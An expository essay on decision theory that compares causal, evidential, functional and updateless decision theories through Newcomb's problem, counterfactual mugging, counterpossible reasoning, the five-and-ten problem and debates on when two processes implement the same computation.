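Many people would nevertheless pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the vivid descriptions or the moral overtones of the hitchhiker case explain the different choices, and they distrust intuitions that vary in this way. But the moral difference could be a good reason to choose differently. The hitchhiker made a promise to someone who saved her life, while the agent in front of the boxes has made no promise. A person who pays because she keeps her promises can take both boxes without being inconsistent.

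Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from precommitment. If CDT and EDT agents knew about the transparent boxes in advance, both would bind themselves to one-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. An agent who does this doesn't need advance notice or have to spend anything on contracts and penalties.

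Their argument from the value of information is aimed at EDT. Economists commonly hold that a rational agent should never expect free information to make her worse off. Yet an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold before approaching the transparent boxes. If the predictor then forecasts her blindfolded choice, she is back in the original problem, where she one-boxes and expects $990,000. With her eyes open she expects $11,000, so the blindfold is worth $979,000 to her. The argument doesn't apply to CDT, since a CDT agent takes both boxes with or without a blindfold. It is also less damaging to EDT than it looks, because in games between several players, being known to have information can be a disadvantage when the other players adjust to it. The predictor likewise adjusts to what a sighted agent would do.

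A two-boxer can resist the argument from precommitment by denying that a plan that is rational to adopt must also be rational to carry out. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz holds that two-boxing is the rational choice when the boxes are transparent, even though most people who make it leave with $1,000. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, he calls a plan "rationally choosable" if it would be rational to pick it from a menu of whole plans, and "rationally implementable" if the agent could rationally follow it at each step. The argument from precommitment depends on the principle that every choosable plan is implementable. Schwarz found that an attractive form of CDT violates this principle in a sequence of choices that begins with Newcomb's problem. A defender of that form of CDT will therefore reject the principle, and a one-boxer who relies on it has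 to argue for it separately.

Bermúdez (2010) raised a related problem for resolute choice, which means keeping to an earlier plan that one would otherwise now prefer to abandon. He argued that resoluteness seems compelling from a different perspective than the one from which it could guide action. The figures of $990,010 and $11,000 come from the agent's *ex ante* beliefs, which she held before she looked, but she acts after looking, when she knows the million is there.

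Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT agents, given the chance, would modify themselves to stop using CDT in future problems. Under CDT, this change is worth making only before the prediction. The two think a theory whose followers would abandon it is a poor candidate for the correct account of rational choice. Some causal theorists accept the inconsistency and call it rational.

### A simulation in a history that did not happen

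In the transparent problem, an agent with the best policy usually has a million dollars in front of her. In *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Vladimir Nesov devised a case in which the agent who follows the best policy gets nothing in return. An honest and reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid the $100 on tails. The agent learns all this only after the toss, when Omega tells her that the coin landed tails and asks for the money.

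CDT and EDT agents refuse, at least if they are sure that they are not Omega's simulation. Paying costs $100 and brings them nothing. Judged *ex ante*, though, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, so a UDT agent pays. Nesov designed the case so that the agent has no chance to sign a contract or otherwise bind herself in advance. If she pays, it is only because of how she reasons after the coin has landed.

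Dai wrote the same problem as a program, with heads and tails swapped and $100 in the agent's account at the start. A policy of paying leaves an average of $5,050 in the account and one of refusing leaves $100, a difference of $4,950 again. The predictor does not need to be very good. If a policy of paying raises by r the probability that Omega predicts payment, the policy gains 0.5 × r × $10,000 on average and costs 0.5 × $100, so paying is better whenever r is above 1%.

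In Newcomb's problem with a simulating predictor, the computation runs twice. In the coin-toss case, Omega needs a simulation only if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails and Omega doesn't run one, the computation runs only in the agent's brain. Someone could therefore accept that a brain and its simulation make a single choice, take one box in Newcomb's problem, and still refuse to give Omega the $100. To justify paying, she also has to care about runs of her computation in histories she knows did not happen.

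How much she should care depends on her prior, and Nesov added a postscript that raises a problem with this. In it, the coin is deterministic and was always going to land tails, so nobody was ever going to receive $10,000. An agent whose prior gives heads a probability of one half still pays, while an agent whose prior includes enough physics to predict the toss refuses. UDT takes the prior as given, so it does not by itself determine which agent is right.

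One of the first readers to reply to Nesov's post imagined a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Let p be the prior probability that the agent meets No-mega, and suppose that otherwise she meets Omega. Paying Omega is then worth (1 − p) × $4,950, and refusing is worth p × $10,000, so she should pay only if p is below about 33%. An updateless agent has to take No-mega into account even when she is facing Omega and knows that No-mega will never appear. Her defenders can fairly answer that most people have no reason to think No-mega at all likely, but that answer makes her decision depend on her earlier guesses about predictors she never meets.

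### Policies without a shared computation

Philosophers reached a similar theory without treating the agent as a computation. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) started from cases in which agents who follow standard decision theory and cannot bind themselves make a series of choices that ends in disaster. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had argued that such disasters do not count against a decision rule if the agent could have avoided them by binding herself. Meacham suggested rejecting this defence and proposed cohesive decision theory, which tells an agent to do what she would have wanted to bind herself to do from an earlier or hypothetical starting point.

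Cohesive decision theory has a causal and an evidential form. In Newcomb's problem, a cohesive causal theorist takes one box because a CDT agent would bind herself to do so before the prediction. She can do this and still hold that her brain and the simulation make two separate choices.

The causal form depends on when the agent imagines binding herself. Suppose Omega scans her on Monday and tosses the coin on Tuesday. On Sunday, a CDT agent would bind herself to pay, because the scan would record her commitment. On Monday evening she would not, even though she doesn't yet know how the coin will land, because nothing she does can affect the scan anymore. UDT gives the same answer on both days, because its agent evaluates the output of S wherever S runs, whether or not the scan has already taken place.

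A 2026 proposal goes further and treats these recommendations as a matter of cooperating with one's past self, not of decision theory. Everybody agrees that committing oneself in advance can be beneficial, so the agent should make one very general commitment now, to act in future as she would have wanted to commit herself to act. When Omega later asks for $100, she pays out of loyalty to that commitment, and can admit that paying is irrational at that moment. The proposal is meant to lead to the same actions as UDT, even when a predictor's rare mistake leaves the agent facing a bomb.

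This explains why somebody might pay, and it doesn't require any view about abstract computations. But it offers less to an agent who never made the commitment, because committing today cannot fill the box if a predictor examined her last week. To recommend one-boxing to her, one must either appeal to a hypothetical earlier standpoint, as Meacham does, or claim that her choice and the prediction are outputs of the same computation.

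### Where UDT and FDT differ

With closed boxes, UDT and FDT agents take one box for nearly the same reason. The agent has only one observation to plan for, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing an act, and the same output determines both the prediction and what she does. The other cases produce these results, if the agent is sure that she is not a simulation:

| | Closed box | Transparent box, seen full | Counterfactual mugging, after tails |
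|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Two-box | Two-box | Refuse |
| EDT | One-box | Two-box | Refuse |
| FDT | One-box | One-box | Pay, if P still gives heads a probability of one half |
| UDT 1.1 | One-box | One-box | Pay |

FDT's entry in the last column is conditional because the observation x in its equation only determines which node Fiona sets. If "the coin landed tails" is only part of x, her probabilities P still give heads a probability of one half, and she pays. If she has already updated P on the result, she refuses. UDT removes this ambiguity by requiring the agent to use her prior. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* contrasts updateless theories with an "updateful" form of timeless decision theory, FDT's predecessor, in which the agent updates her beliefs on what she sees before choosing.

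FDT's published equation also selects an act for one observation, as UDT 1 does. In the transparent-boxes problem, Fiona estimates her response to an empty box rather than choosing it. If q is the probability that she would two-box on seeing an empty box, she values one-boxing on a full box at $990,000 + q × $10. UDT 1.1 chooses both responses together. Choosing them together makes no difference here, because one-boxing on a full box is better whatever q is, but Fiona would have the same trouble as UDT 1 in the problem with two labelled copies. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version of FDT that selects policies, and that the change matters only in certain problems with several agents.

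Even in that version, FDT and UDT agents work out a policy's consequences differently. Fiona uses a graph, much as a CDT agent does. A UDT agent has no graph and instead asks how probable each history is, supposing that she implements the policy, which is closer to how an EDT agent reasons. Somebody therefore has to supply the graph's arrows for FDT and the mathematical intuition for UDT. Either agent must somehow reason about what would happen if her algorithm returned an output that, mathematically, it does not return.

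## What does it mean to suppose that a fixed computation gave another output?

In Newcomb's problem, Fiona's decision function outputs "one-box", and mathematically it could not have output anything else. But to choose, she has to ask what would happen if it output "two-box", and an updateless agent asks a similar question about its own algorithm. Philosophers call a "what if" statement with a logically or mathematically impossible supposition a counterpossible. An FDT agent has to evaluate at least one counterpossible whenever she has more than one option.

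### What follows from an impossibility

On a widely used philosophical account of ordinary "what if" statements, "if A were so, O would be so" is true when O holds in all the closest possible worlds where A holds. This is roughly how Kment puts it in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*. But there is no possible world where Fiona's function outputs "two-box", so every statement that begins "if her function output 'two-box'" is trivially true, including both the statement that Box B would be empty and the statement that it would be full.

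In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz reached the same difficulty by considering how mathematicians reason from false suppositions. To prove that there is no largest prime, a mathematician supposes that there is one, multiplies all the primes together, adds one, and shows that the result has a prime factor missing from the list. She accepts everything that follows from her supposition, including the contradiction. If Fiona reasons this way from a false statement about her function, she can derive anything, including, in Schwarz's example, that the box would contain a round square.

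The supposition also seems to make Fiona's probabilities incoherent. While she imagines two-boxing, she presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic, which she needs to add up her winnings. But elementary arithmetic and the definition of her function together entail that the function outputs "one-box". She is then certain of some premises and certain that their conclusion is false, which violates the laws of probability. Schwarz noted that this undermines a claim in the original paper on FDT, where Yudkowsky and Soares say that a representation theorem by the philosopher James Joyce applies to their theory. Joyce's theorem derives the rule of maximizing expected utility from more basic conditions on preference and belief, but it assumes that an agent's probabilities stay coherent under each supposition.

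Schwarz also thought the supposition too general. We know fairly well how to suppose that somebody struck a particular match at noon, but a statement about what a function outputs has no time or place, and he knew of no good model for supposing such a thing, even when it is possible. Say the function outputs B for one problem and B′ for another. When Fiona supposes that it outputs A for the first, does it still output B′ for the second? If not, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

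In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill tried to imagine the closest world where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Because the laws of nature rely on mathematics, he arrived at a world where either mathematics is radically different or a single contradiction has made every mathematical statement true. He expected neither world to contain atoms or anything of value. If Fiona used such worlds to evaluate the outputs her function doesn't give, whatever output it does give would look best by comparison.

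Fiona's graph lets her avoid the worst of these problems. She sets one node and follows the arrows, rather than deriving everything that follows from her supposition or searching for the nearest world where it holds. No arrow runs from her function to the rest of arithmetic or to the existence of atoms. Her probabilities can also stay coherent, as long as the graph leaves out the axioms and the code that fix the function's output. The graph for the transparent boxes also resolves Schwarz's question about other problems, because "full" and "empty" have separate nodes with no arrow between them. But somebody had to make all these decisions when drawing the graph. The objections therefore apply to the choice of arrows, and FDT has no general account of what makes one set of arrows correct.

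### Reasoning about unproved mathematics

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false. The conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. Either it or its negation is probably a contradiction, and nobody knew which when Yudkowsky and Soares were writing. They add that Fiona needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if her function gave a different output. People can already, to some extent, notice when someone is predicting them and take that into account.

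The comparison works for an agent who has not yet worked out what she will do. To her, "my function outputs 'two-box'" is like an unproved conjecture. She can give it a probability between 0 and 1 and reason from it without running into a contradiction. But Fiona is nearly certain that she will one-box, so for her the supposition is more like a statement that mathematicians know to be false, and she still relies on it to explain why she will one-box.

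Their comparison with Fermat's last theorem is a better match. Before Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, mathematicians had shown that a counterexample would produce an elliptic curve with a very unexpected property. It still seems right to say that elliptic curves would be different if the theorem were false. But now that the theorem has been proved, we can just as validly derive from its falsity that elliptic curves would be exactly as they are. So we can't decide which of the two statements is the better guide by looking at what can be proved from the supposition, and FDT lacks another way to decide.

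Human skill at dealing with predictors may not be evidence about counterpossibles either. Someone who asks what a friend would have predicted if she were going to two-box may be imagining herself as a slightly different person, which is a possible situation.

### An agent that searches for proofs

Dai did not say how an updateless agent's "mathematical intuition" should work. One option is for the agent to search for proofs. For example, a program called Agent could have its own source code and that of its world, a second program called World. World runs Agent once as the predictor's simulation, fills box B if the output is "one-box", and then runs Agent again to make the choice.

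Statements about programs can be translated into statements about numbers, so Agent can reason about both programs using ordinary arithmetic. It works like this:

1. Check every proof up to some very large length, and list each result of the form "if Agent outputs a, World pays u".
2. Output the act that appears in the list with the largest payoff.

One of the proofs it finds is short:

1. Suppose that Agent outputs "one-box".
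2. Agent is deterministic and has the same input each time, so it outputs "one-box" on both runs.
3. Because of the first run, box B contains $1,000,000.
4. Because of the second run, the $1,000 stays on the table.
5. Therefore, if Agent outputs "one-box", World pays $1,000,000.

The same steps starting from "two-box" lead to a payoff of $1,000. Neither proof requires knowing what Agent actually outputs. Agent finds both proofs and takes one box. Step 2 of the proof establishes the connection between Agent's decision and the prediction, so nobody has to draw an arrow from one to the other. That step is easy only because the predictor runs Agent's own code. If she ran a different program, Agent would have to prove that the two programs give the same output.

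In these proofs, "if X then Y" has its standard logical meaning, so it is true whenever X is false. Since Agent doesn't two-box, it is true in this sense that if Agent outputs "two-box", World pays $5,000,000. If Agent found a proof of that statement, it would two-box to get the larger sum. Ordinary arithmetic proves only truths, so World would then pay $5,000,000 to a two-boxer, which it never does. Every proof of the statement must therefore be too long for Agent to reach. Schwarz is right that anything follows from an impossible supposition, but Agent decides before it can derive the absurd consequences.

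### Five dollars or ten

A small change to the design removes this protection. A $5 bill and a $10 bill are on a table, and World pays the agent whichever bill it takes. The new agent searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays more than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Given a long enough search, the agent takes the $5, even though the rule looks sensible.

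Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing".

1. Suppose that S has a proof within the agent's search. The agent then takes the $5 and gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
2. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half of S is true as well, in the logician's sense of "if".
3. So if S is provable, S is true. Arithmetic can establish this much just by examining the agent's code.
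4. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that whenever arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S is true", it also proves S.
5. So S is provable, and the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

People who study such agents call this the five-and-ten problem, and they call the proof of S spurious, although it contains no mistake. The agent leaves the $10 because it has proved that taking the $10 pays nothing, and the proof is correct because the agent leaves the $10. The earlier design avoids the problem because it also lists the direct proof that taking the $10 pays $10, and then chooses the act with the largest payoff it has found. This is reliable only when the agent can find a direct proof of the best act's payoff.

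The standard fix is a rule called playing chicken. Before comparing payoffs, the agent searches for a proof that it will not take a particular option, and if it finds one, it immediately takes that option. As long as arithmetic is sound, it will never find such a proof, because taking the option would make the proof's conclusion false. The rule also eliminates the spurious proof that taking the $10 pays nothing. The agent can easily prove that taking the $10 pays $10, so if it could also prove that taking the $10 pays nothing, it could combine the two into a proof that it won't take the $10. The rule guarantees that the agent can't find that combined proof, provided that it searches a little further for proofs about its choice than for proofs about payoffs.

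Under this rule, the agent can no longer prove what it will do before it does it, even when its choice is obvious to everybody else. It must also do something disastrous if it ever proves that it won't. And spurious proofs can return in another form, as in the troll bridge problem. Crossing a bridge is worth $10, but a troll will destroy the bridge if the agent crosses only because its axioms are inconsistent. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing would lead to disaster. It would then cross only if the rule forced it to, or if it had also proved something contradictory about crossing. Either would mean that its axioms are inconsistent, so the troll would destroy the bridge. Thus, if the agent can prove that crossing leads to disaster, crossing does lead to disaster, and by Löb's theorem the agent can therefore prove that it does. So the agent doesn't cross, although it could have done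 so safely.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent facing a real predictor can rarely prove what each option pays. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. These probabilities serve as prices in an imagined market where traders buy and sell bets on the statements. The prices must be such that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, if no efficient procedure can predict a remote digit of π better than chance, the method gives each possible value a probability of about 10%.

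This is a partial answer to Schwarz's worry about coherence. The probabilities become coherent only in the limit, but they are useful long before that. An agent who is uncertain about her function's output could also calculate the probability that box B is full given that the output is "two-box". Yudkowsky and Soares mention the hope of an "evidential version of FDT" along these lines, but they point out that nobody has a definition of conditional probability that works for false logical sentences.

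If the agent is nearly certain that she will one-box, her estimate of what two-boxing would bring depends on very unlikely possibilities. Yudkowsky and Soares use the cosmic ray problem to show how badly this can go for an EDT agent. The agent can take $1 or $100. A cosmic ray has a tiny chance of reversing her choice, in which case she will need a $1,000 hospital check-up. If she is nearly sure that she will take the $1, taking the $100 would be a sign that a ray has hit her, and she would expect to lose $900. So she takes the $1, which confirms her belief that she takes it. As in the five-and-ten problem, a belief about an option stops her from choosing it, and the belief stays accurate because she doesn't choose it.

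A designer could break the circle by making the agent occasionally try each option at random. In Newcomb's problem, what the agent learns from these trials depends on whether the predictor foresees them. If it does, she will usually find the opaque box empty when she two-boxes, and will learn to one-box. If it doesn't, an agent who usually one-boxes will find the opaque box full when she randomly two-boxes, and will learn that two-boxing pays $1,000 more. So logical induction gives an agent sensible beliefs about what a computation will output, but it doesn't settle which of them she should hold fixed when she considers a different output.

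### A supposition that could be true

Schwarz did not see why FDT needs an impossible supposition. He suggested that the agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". This supposition could be true, because some possible agents do choose A, even if they don't follow FDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares had considered and rejected a similar idea. In their version, the agent goes through a list of other functions, asks what would happen if she used each one to make her decisions, and imitates the best. But the predictor forecasts the output of the function she really runs, and that function is not on the list. To keep the forecast in line with her choice, she has to imagine the predictor forecasting as though her real function behaved like the one she is considering, so she is again supposing something impossible.

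Their objection is weaker when the predictor scanned the agent last week. If she had already been the kind of agent who two-boxes, the scan would have recorded that, the simulation would have two-boxed, and box B would now be empty. Supposing this doesn't require any change to mathematics, since different brains give different scans. It also gives FDT's answer in Newcomb's problem with a simulating predictor.

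Schwarz's supposition that the agent had been a different kind of person doesn't always give FDT's answer in the prisoner's dilemma against a twin. Suppose the twin came to reason as the agent does by a completely separate route, like the calculators that humans and aliens invented independently. The twin would then have been the same even if the agent had been a different kind of person, so on Schwarz's supposition she should defect, whereas FDT recommends cooperating. In Newcomb's problem, the supposition supports one-boxing because the prediction is a record of the agent's earlier self, without treating her brain and the simulation as making a single choice. A two-boxer can fairly reply that the agent cannot now choose what kind of person the predictor scanned last week.

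In 2026, a critic of FDT raised another problem, which arises if the agent evaluates an option by asking how much money she would expect to have if she learned that she was disposed to choose it. In one version of Newcomb's problem, some people carry a gene that makes them likely to two-box, and the predictor looks only for the gene. Learning that she is a one-boxer would give the agent evidence that she lacks the gene, so this method recommends one-boxing, although FDT is supposed to recommend two-boxing here. The method also advises against smoking in the smoking lesion problem. The critic concluded that the method turns FDT into an updateless form of EDT.

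The critic also considered restricting the method, so that the agent asks only what her disposition would reveal about the output of other algorithms. A lesion is not an algorithm, so the restricted method would allow her to smoke. But suppose that the lesion does no damage directly, and some algorithm checks for it and harms whoever has it. Under the restricted method, she should then not smoke, even though her choice has no more influence on the lesion than before.

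This objection succeeds against anyone who replaces the counterpossible with a conditional probability, unless the agent already knows how common the gene is among people who reason exactly as she does, in which case reaching a conclusion tells her nothing more about her genes. The objection doesn't directly apply to Schwarz's suggestion if the agent asks what would have been the case rather than what she would learn. She can suppose that she had a different disposition but the same genes. She then has to decide which of her traits to change in this supposition and which to leave alone. This is the same problem as drawing Fiona's arrows, but it concerns people and their histories rather than impossible mathematics.

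### Does CDT suppose impossibilities too?

FDT's defenders reply that their opponents have the same problem. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine asking Carl, the CDT agent, what would have happened if he had taken one box against a perfect predictor. Carl, who took both boxes and is leaving with $1,000, says he would have left with nothing. He is imagining that a predictor he knows to be perfect made a mistake. In an exchange published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Soares argued that any deterministic procedure for choosing must consider impossibilities, because it examines several options and will take only one. He thinks the question is which impossibilities it should imagine.

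*Causal Decision Theory Violates Physics*, a blog post, argues that CDT makes a deterministic agent imagine a contradiction. Its example is Chell, a robot that follows CDT. Only one of Chell's options follows from its present state and the laws of physics. To take the other, Chell would need a different state or different surroundings, or would have to break the laws. But CDT has Chell suppose that it takes the other option while the laws and everything before its act stay the same. The post recommends changing the agent's initial conditions. An update concedes that Yudkowsky and Soares instead change the output of a mathematical function.

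Schwarz denies that CDT requires anything impossible. He says that when we ask what would happen if the agent took one box, we imagine that her decision function outputs "one-box" and she acts on it. Lewis's account of counterfactuals explains how this could work in a deterministic world. According to Kment, the closest worlds where someone acts differently match ours until shortly before the act. Then a small "miracle", an event that violates our laws of nature, occurs and the person acts differently. Such a world is physically impossible if our laws are true, but it is logically possible and contains no false arithmetic. Causal theorists therefore seem to have a much easier task than Fiona.

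### Betting on the past and the laws

The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised bets that make even small miracles troublesome. In Kment's version of one bet, an agent is certain that the world is deterministic and must either raise her arm or keep it down. P is the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws guarantee that she keeps it down.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
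| She raises her arm | $10 | −$1 |
| She keeps it down | $1 | −$10 |

Nothing she does now can affect the past or the laws, so CDT uses the same probability for P whichever she does. Raising her arm leaves her $9 better off whether P is true or false, so CDT recommends it. But she knows that if she raises her arm, P is false and she will lose $1, whereas if she keeps it down, P is true and she will win $1.

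In another of Ahmed's cases, the agent is confident that a certain deterministic theory is true. She has to assert the theory or deny it, and cares only about saying something true. Suppose the theory is true and she asserts it. On Lewis's account, if she had denied it, a small miracle would have occurred, the theory would have been false, and her denial would have been true. So whenever asserting the theory would be saying something true, denying it would be too, and CDT never ranks asserting it above denying it, however confident she is.

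A causal theorist could give up miracles and say that if the agent had acted differently, the laws would have been the same and the past slightly different. This gives the right answers in both cases. But Kment changes the bet on the arm to a bet on whether the laws, whatever they are, guarantee that she keeps her arm down given yesterday's actual state. If she holds the laws fixed, the probability of winning is again the same for both acts, and CDT again recommends the losing side.

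Elga (2022), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proved a more general result that covers every theory that evaluates an option using the agent's probabilities on the supposition that she takes it. Both CDT and EDT do this. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, sets out the proof using two decision problems. Let D be a deterministic theory that the agent is confident is true, and let H be the proposition that the early universe was in one of the states that, under D, lead to her raising her arm.

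- In the first problem, she wins a prize for raising her arm if D is true, or for keeping it down if D is false. She apparently ought to raise it.
- In the second, she gets a large sum m if H is true, and a small sum t for keeping her arm down. This is a Newcomb problem, and keeping her arm down corresponds to two-boxing.

Her probabilities under the two suppositions are:

| | D and H | D, not H | H, not D | Neither |
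|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing she raises her arm | a | 0 | b | c |
| Supposing she keeps it down | 0 | e | d | f |

The zeros stand for contradictions, such as D and H both being true while she keeps her arm down. To raise her arm in the first problem, she needs a > d + f. To keep it down in the second, she needs m(a + b) < m × d + t. A committed two-boxer accepts this however small t is compared with m, so a + b cannot be greater than d. Together, these conditions give d + f < a ≤ d − b, so b + f would have to be less than zero, which is impossible because b and f are probabilities. Elga concluded that causal theorists must give up one of the two answers or stop evaluating options by supposition in this way.

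The proof shows that the charge against CDT is justified only against a causal theorist who keeps both answers. She can do so by dropping the zeros and giving D and H the same probability under both suppositions. But she would then be supposing that she keeps her arm down even though the laws and the past guarantee that she raises it, so she would need an account of impossible suppositions, just as Fiona does.

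Fusco tries to keep both answers without supposing anything impossible. She argues that an agent's beliefs change as she deliberates, because leaning toward an act is evidence about what a predictor expected. In her example, a woman in Hoboken, New Jersey, can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A predictor left $10 in Hoboken if she expected the woman to stay, and $15 in Secaucus if she expected the woman to go. The woman starts out 75% sure that the predictor expected her to stay, so staying is worth $7.50 and going $3.75. As she leans toward staying, she becomes surer that the money is in Hoboken, and she stays. In a second problem, the predictor put $20 in the woman's bank account if she expected the woman to stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus either way. Going is worth $5 more whatever the prediction was, so the woman goes, and as she leans toward going she becomes less confident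 that she has the $20.

The agent starts with the same beliefs in both of Elga's problems, but has different beliefs by the time she acts. Elga's proof shows only that no single set of probabilities supports both answers at the moment of action. If she faces both problems at once, the payoffs add up, and keeping her arm down no longer dominates unless t is larger than the prize for betting correctly on D. When it doesn't dominate, CDT's commitment to two-boxing doesn't apply.

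Fusco's reply shows that a causal theorist can reach both answers from the same starting point. But she says only that the agent's beliefs "can permissibly evolve" toward betting on D, while Elga asked whether the agent is rationally required to say that a theory she believes is true. Fusco also takes no position on whether the past or the laws would have been different. She argues that the agent can decide what to do without knowing.

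Kment revises CDT instead. In his theory, an agent holds fixed every fact that her decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws, and evaluates each option on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. This amounts to following EDT if she is certain that those facts determine what she will do, and CDT if she is certain that they leave her choice open. If she is unsure, she takes a weighted average of the two. In the bet on her arm, she is certain of determinism, so she keeps her arm down and wins $1.

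Kment's agent never has to imagine a miracle or a contradiction, but she doesn't always take two boxes. If she is certain that the past and the laws determine her choice, she evaluates the boxes as an EDT agent does and takes one box. Kment accepts this and restricts the dominance principle that supports two-boxing. On this view, an agent who believes she is a deterministic program should take one box, and she can reach that conclusion while counting her own run and the predictor's as separate events.

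## When are two processes running the same computation?

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), MacAskill compares an ordinary calculator with one from a foreign land. The two are identical except that the foreign one shows a minus sign whenever the ordinary one wouldn't, and leaves it out whenever the ordinary one would show it. Given 6288 + 1048, the ordinary calculator displays 7336 and the foreign one displays −7336. If people in the foreign land use the minus sign as we do, their calculator adds the numbers and then negates the sum, which is a different computation. If a minus sign there means that the number is positive, both calculators are running the same computation, addition.

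MacAskill thinks that whether two physical processes run the same algorithm depends on how somebody interprets their displays, and that there is no deeper fact. Fiona, the FDT agent, counts the predictor's simulation as part of her decision only because it computes the same function as her brain. MacAskill argues that if whether they compute the same function depends on an arbitrary interpretation, then under FDT she should one-box on one interpretation and two-box on another.

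This last step is too hasty. Suppose the predictor's machine prints "2" when the simulated agent takes one box and "1" when she takes both. A predictor who knows the code fills box B on reading "2", so one-boxers still find the million and Fiona should still one-box. A predictor who doesn't know the code fills the box for two-boxers, and Fiona, if she knows about the mistake, should take both boxes. In both cases, she needs to know how the contents of box B depend on her function's output. She can work this out without deciding whether the machine is running her algorithm or a reversed version of it, because that label doesn't change the dependence.

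But FDT also has to distinguish processes that depend on Fiona's function from those that only happen to match it. If we can choose labels however we like, we can make almost anything match.

### Rocks, walls and economies

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical object carries out every finite computation that takes no input. On his view, a rock carries out the computation of a simple machine that alternates between two states, A and B. Putnam assumed that the rock's exact physical state never repeats, because the rock constantly exchanges heat with its surroundings. So over seven minutes, we can use "A" for the states it was in during the odd-numbered minutes and "B" for the rest. Under these names the rock has gone through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, just as the machine would. Other names would match it to other machines.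 John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of moving molecules in it had the right structure.

If they were right, Fiona's function would be running in every rock and wall, and someone using FDT could not dismiss any correlation as accidental. Most philosophers of computation think they were wrong but disagree about why.

David Chalmers and Jack Copeland both objected in 1996 that Putnam's names fit only what the rock happened to do. They argued that a real implementation would also have gone through the right states if it had started differently or received another input. Chalmers noticed that this condition is too weak, because an object containing a clock and an adjustable dial can satisfy it for every simple machine without inputs. So he also required separate parts of the computation's state to correspond to separate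 parts of the object. Gualtiero Piccinini holds that only mechanisms whose function is to process inputs according to a rule can compute, which excludes rocks. Others hold that a computer's states must represent something.

Chalmers's condition is the most useful one for Newcomb's problem. A predictor could toss a coin and fill box B because it landed heads. If we call heads "one-box", the coin has given the same output as Fiona's function on this problem. But if the transparent box had held $2,000,000, Fiona would have taken both boxes, while the coin would still have landed heads. A faithful simulation would have changed its answer when she did. We can check whether a simulation does this by running it on other problems, without supposing anything impossible.

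The condition doesn't determine what the foreign calculator computes, because its answers fit both descriptions whatever keys somebody presses. Electronic circuits raise the same difficulty. A circuit whose output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high computes "and" if high voltage stands for "true", but "or" if low voltage does. How people use the circuit may settle which it computes, but Fiona doesn't need to know, for the same reason she doesn't care which numeral the predictor's machine prints.

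MacAskill also worries about processes that nobody built to predict anything. On most accounts of computation, a physical process runs many algorithms, because it matches each of them under a different mapping. If the process underlying some part of the US economy happens to match Fiona's algorithm, then when she supposes that her function outputs "two-box", she must also suppose that the economy changes. That could greatly alter the value of the outcome, even though the economy has nothing to do with the boxes.

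Chalmers's condition excludes matches that depend on choosing labels after the event. If part of the economy responded as Fiona does across a wide range of problems, FDT's defenders could accept that she should take it into account, as she would any other copy. But part of the economy is extremely unlikely to match a detailed description of her reasoning by accident.

An unrelated process is much more likely to match a rough description of a function. Suppose we describe Fiona's function only as "take the larger prize if it is more than a thousand times the smaller one". Then any market that reacts when one price is more than a thousand times another computes the same function. A more detailed description excludes the market, but a very detailed one also excludes a simulation that rounds its numbers differently from her brain. FDT needs a level of detail between these extremes, and its equation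 doesn't specify one.

### Equivalences the agent can use

A 2026 proposal called pragmatic FDT tries to do without a general definition of "the same algorithm". It counts two functions as equivalent if one can be turned into the other by relabelling inputs and outputs. In symbols, f and g are equivalent if

g(i(x)) = o(f(x))

for every input x in the range that matters. Here i translates inputs for f into inputs for g, o translates outputs in the same way, and both translations can be reversed. For the two calculators, i leaves the keys alone and o reverses the minus sign, so they are equivalent whatever the foreigners mean by the sign.

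The translation may cover only some inputs and may group many physical states together. For example, two thermostats with no circuitry in common can be equivalent in that they switch on the heating under the same conditions.

The agent then decides in four steps.

1. She works out what CDT recommends and what it is worth. This is her default.
2. She looks for equivalences between her own decision process and other parts of the world.
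3. For each one, she finds the way of deciding that would be best if the other process followed suit. She weights the result by her probability that the equivalence holds, and otherwise assumes that the world behaves as CDT expects.
4. If the best of these plans beats the default, she adopts it. If none does, she follows CDT.

The second step relies on methods that people already use. A copy of a program on another computer is an easy case, apart from hardware faults and differences in timing. Two sorting programs can use different methods and always return the same list. If the agent cannot look inside a process, she can test it on a wide variety of inputs, looking for one where its answer differs from hers. She can also use randomised trials to check whether a predictor's success comes from something superficial. The proposer says that nobody has suggested an equivalence between the US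 economy and anyone's brain that is plausible and that an agent could use.

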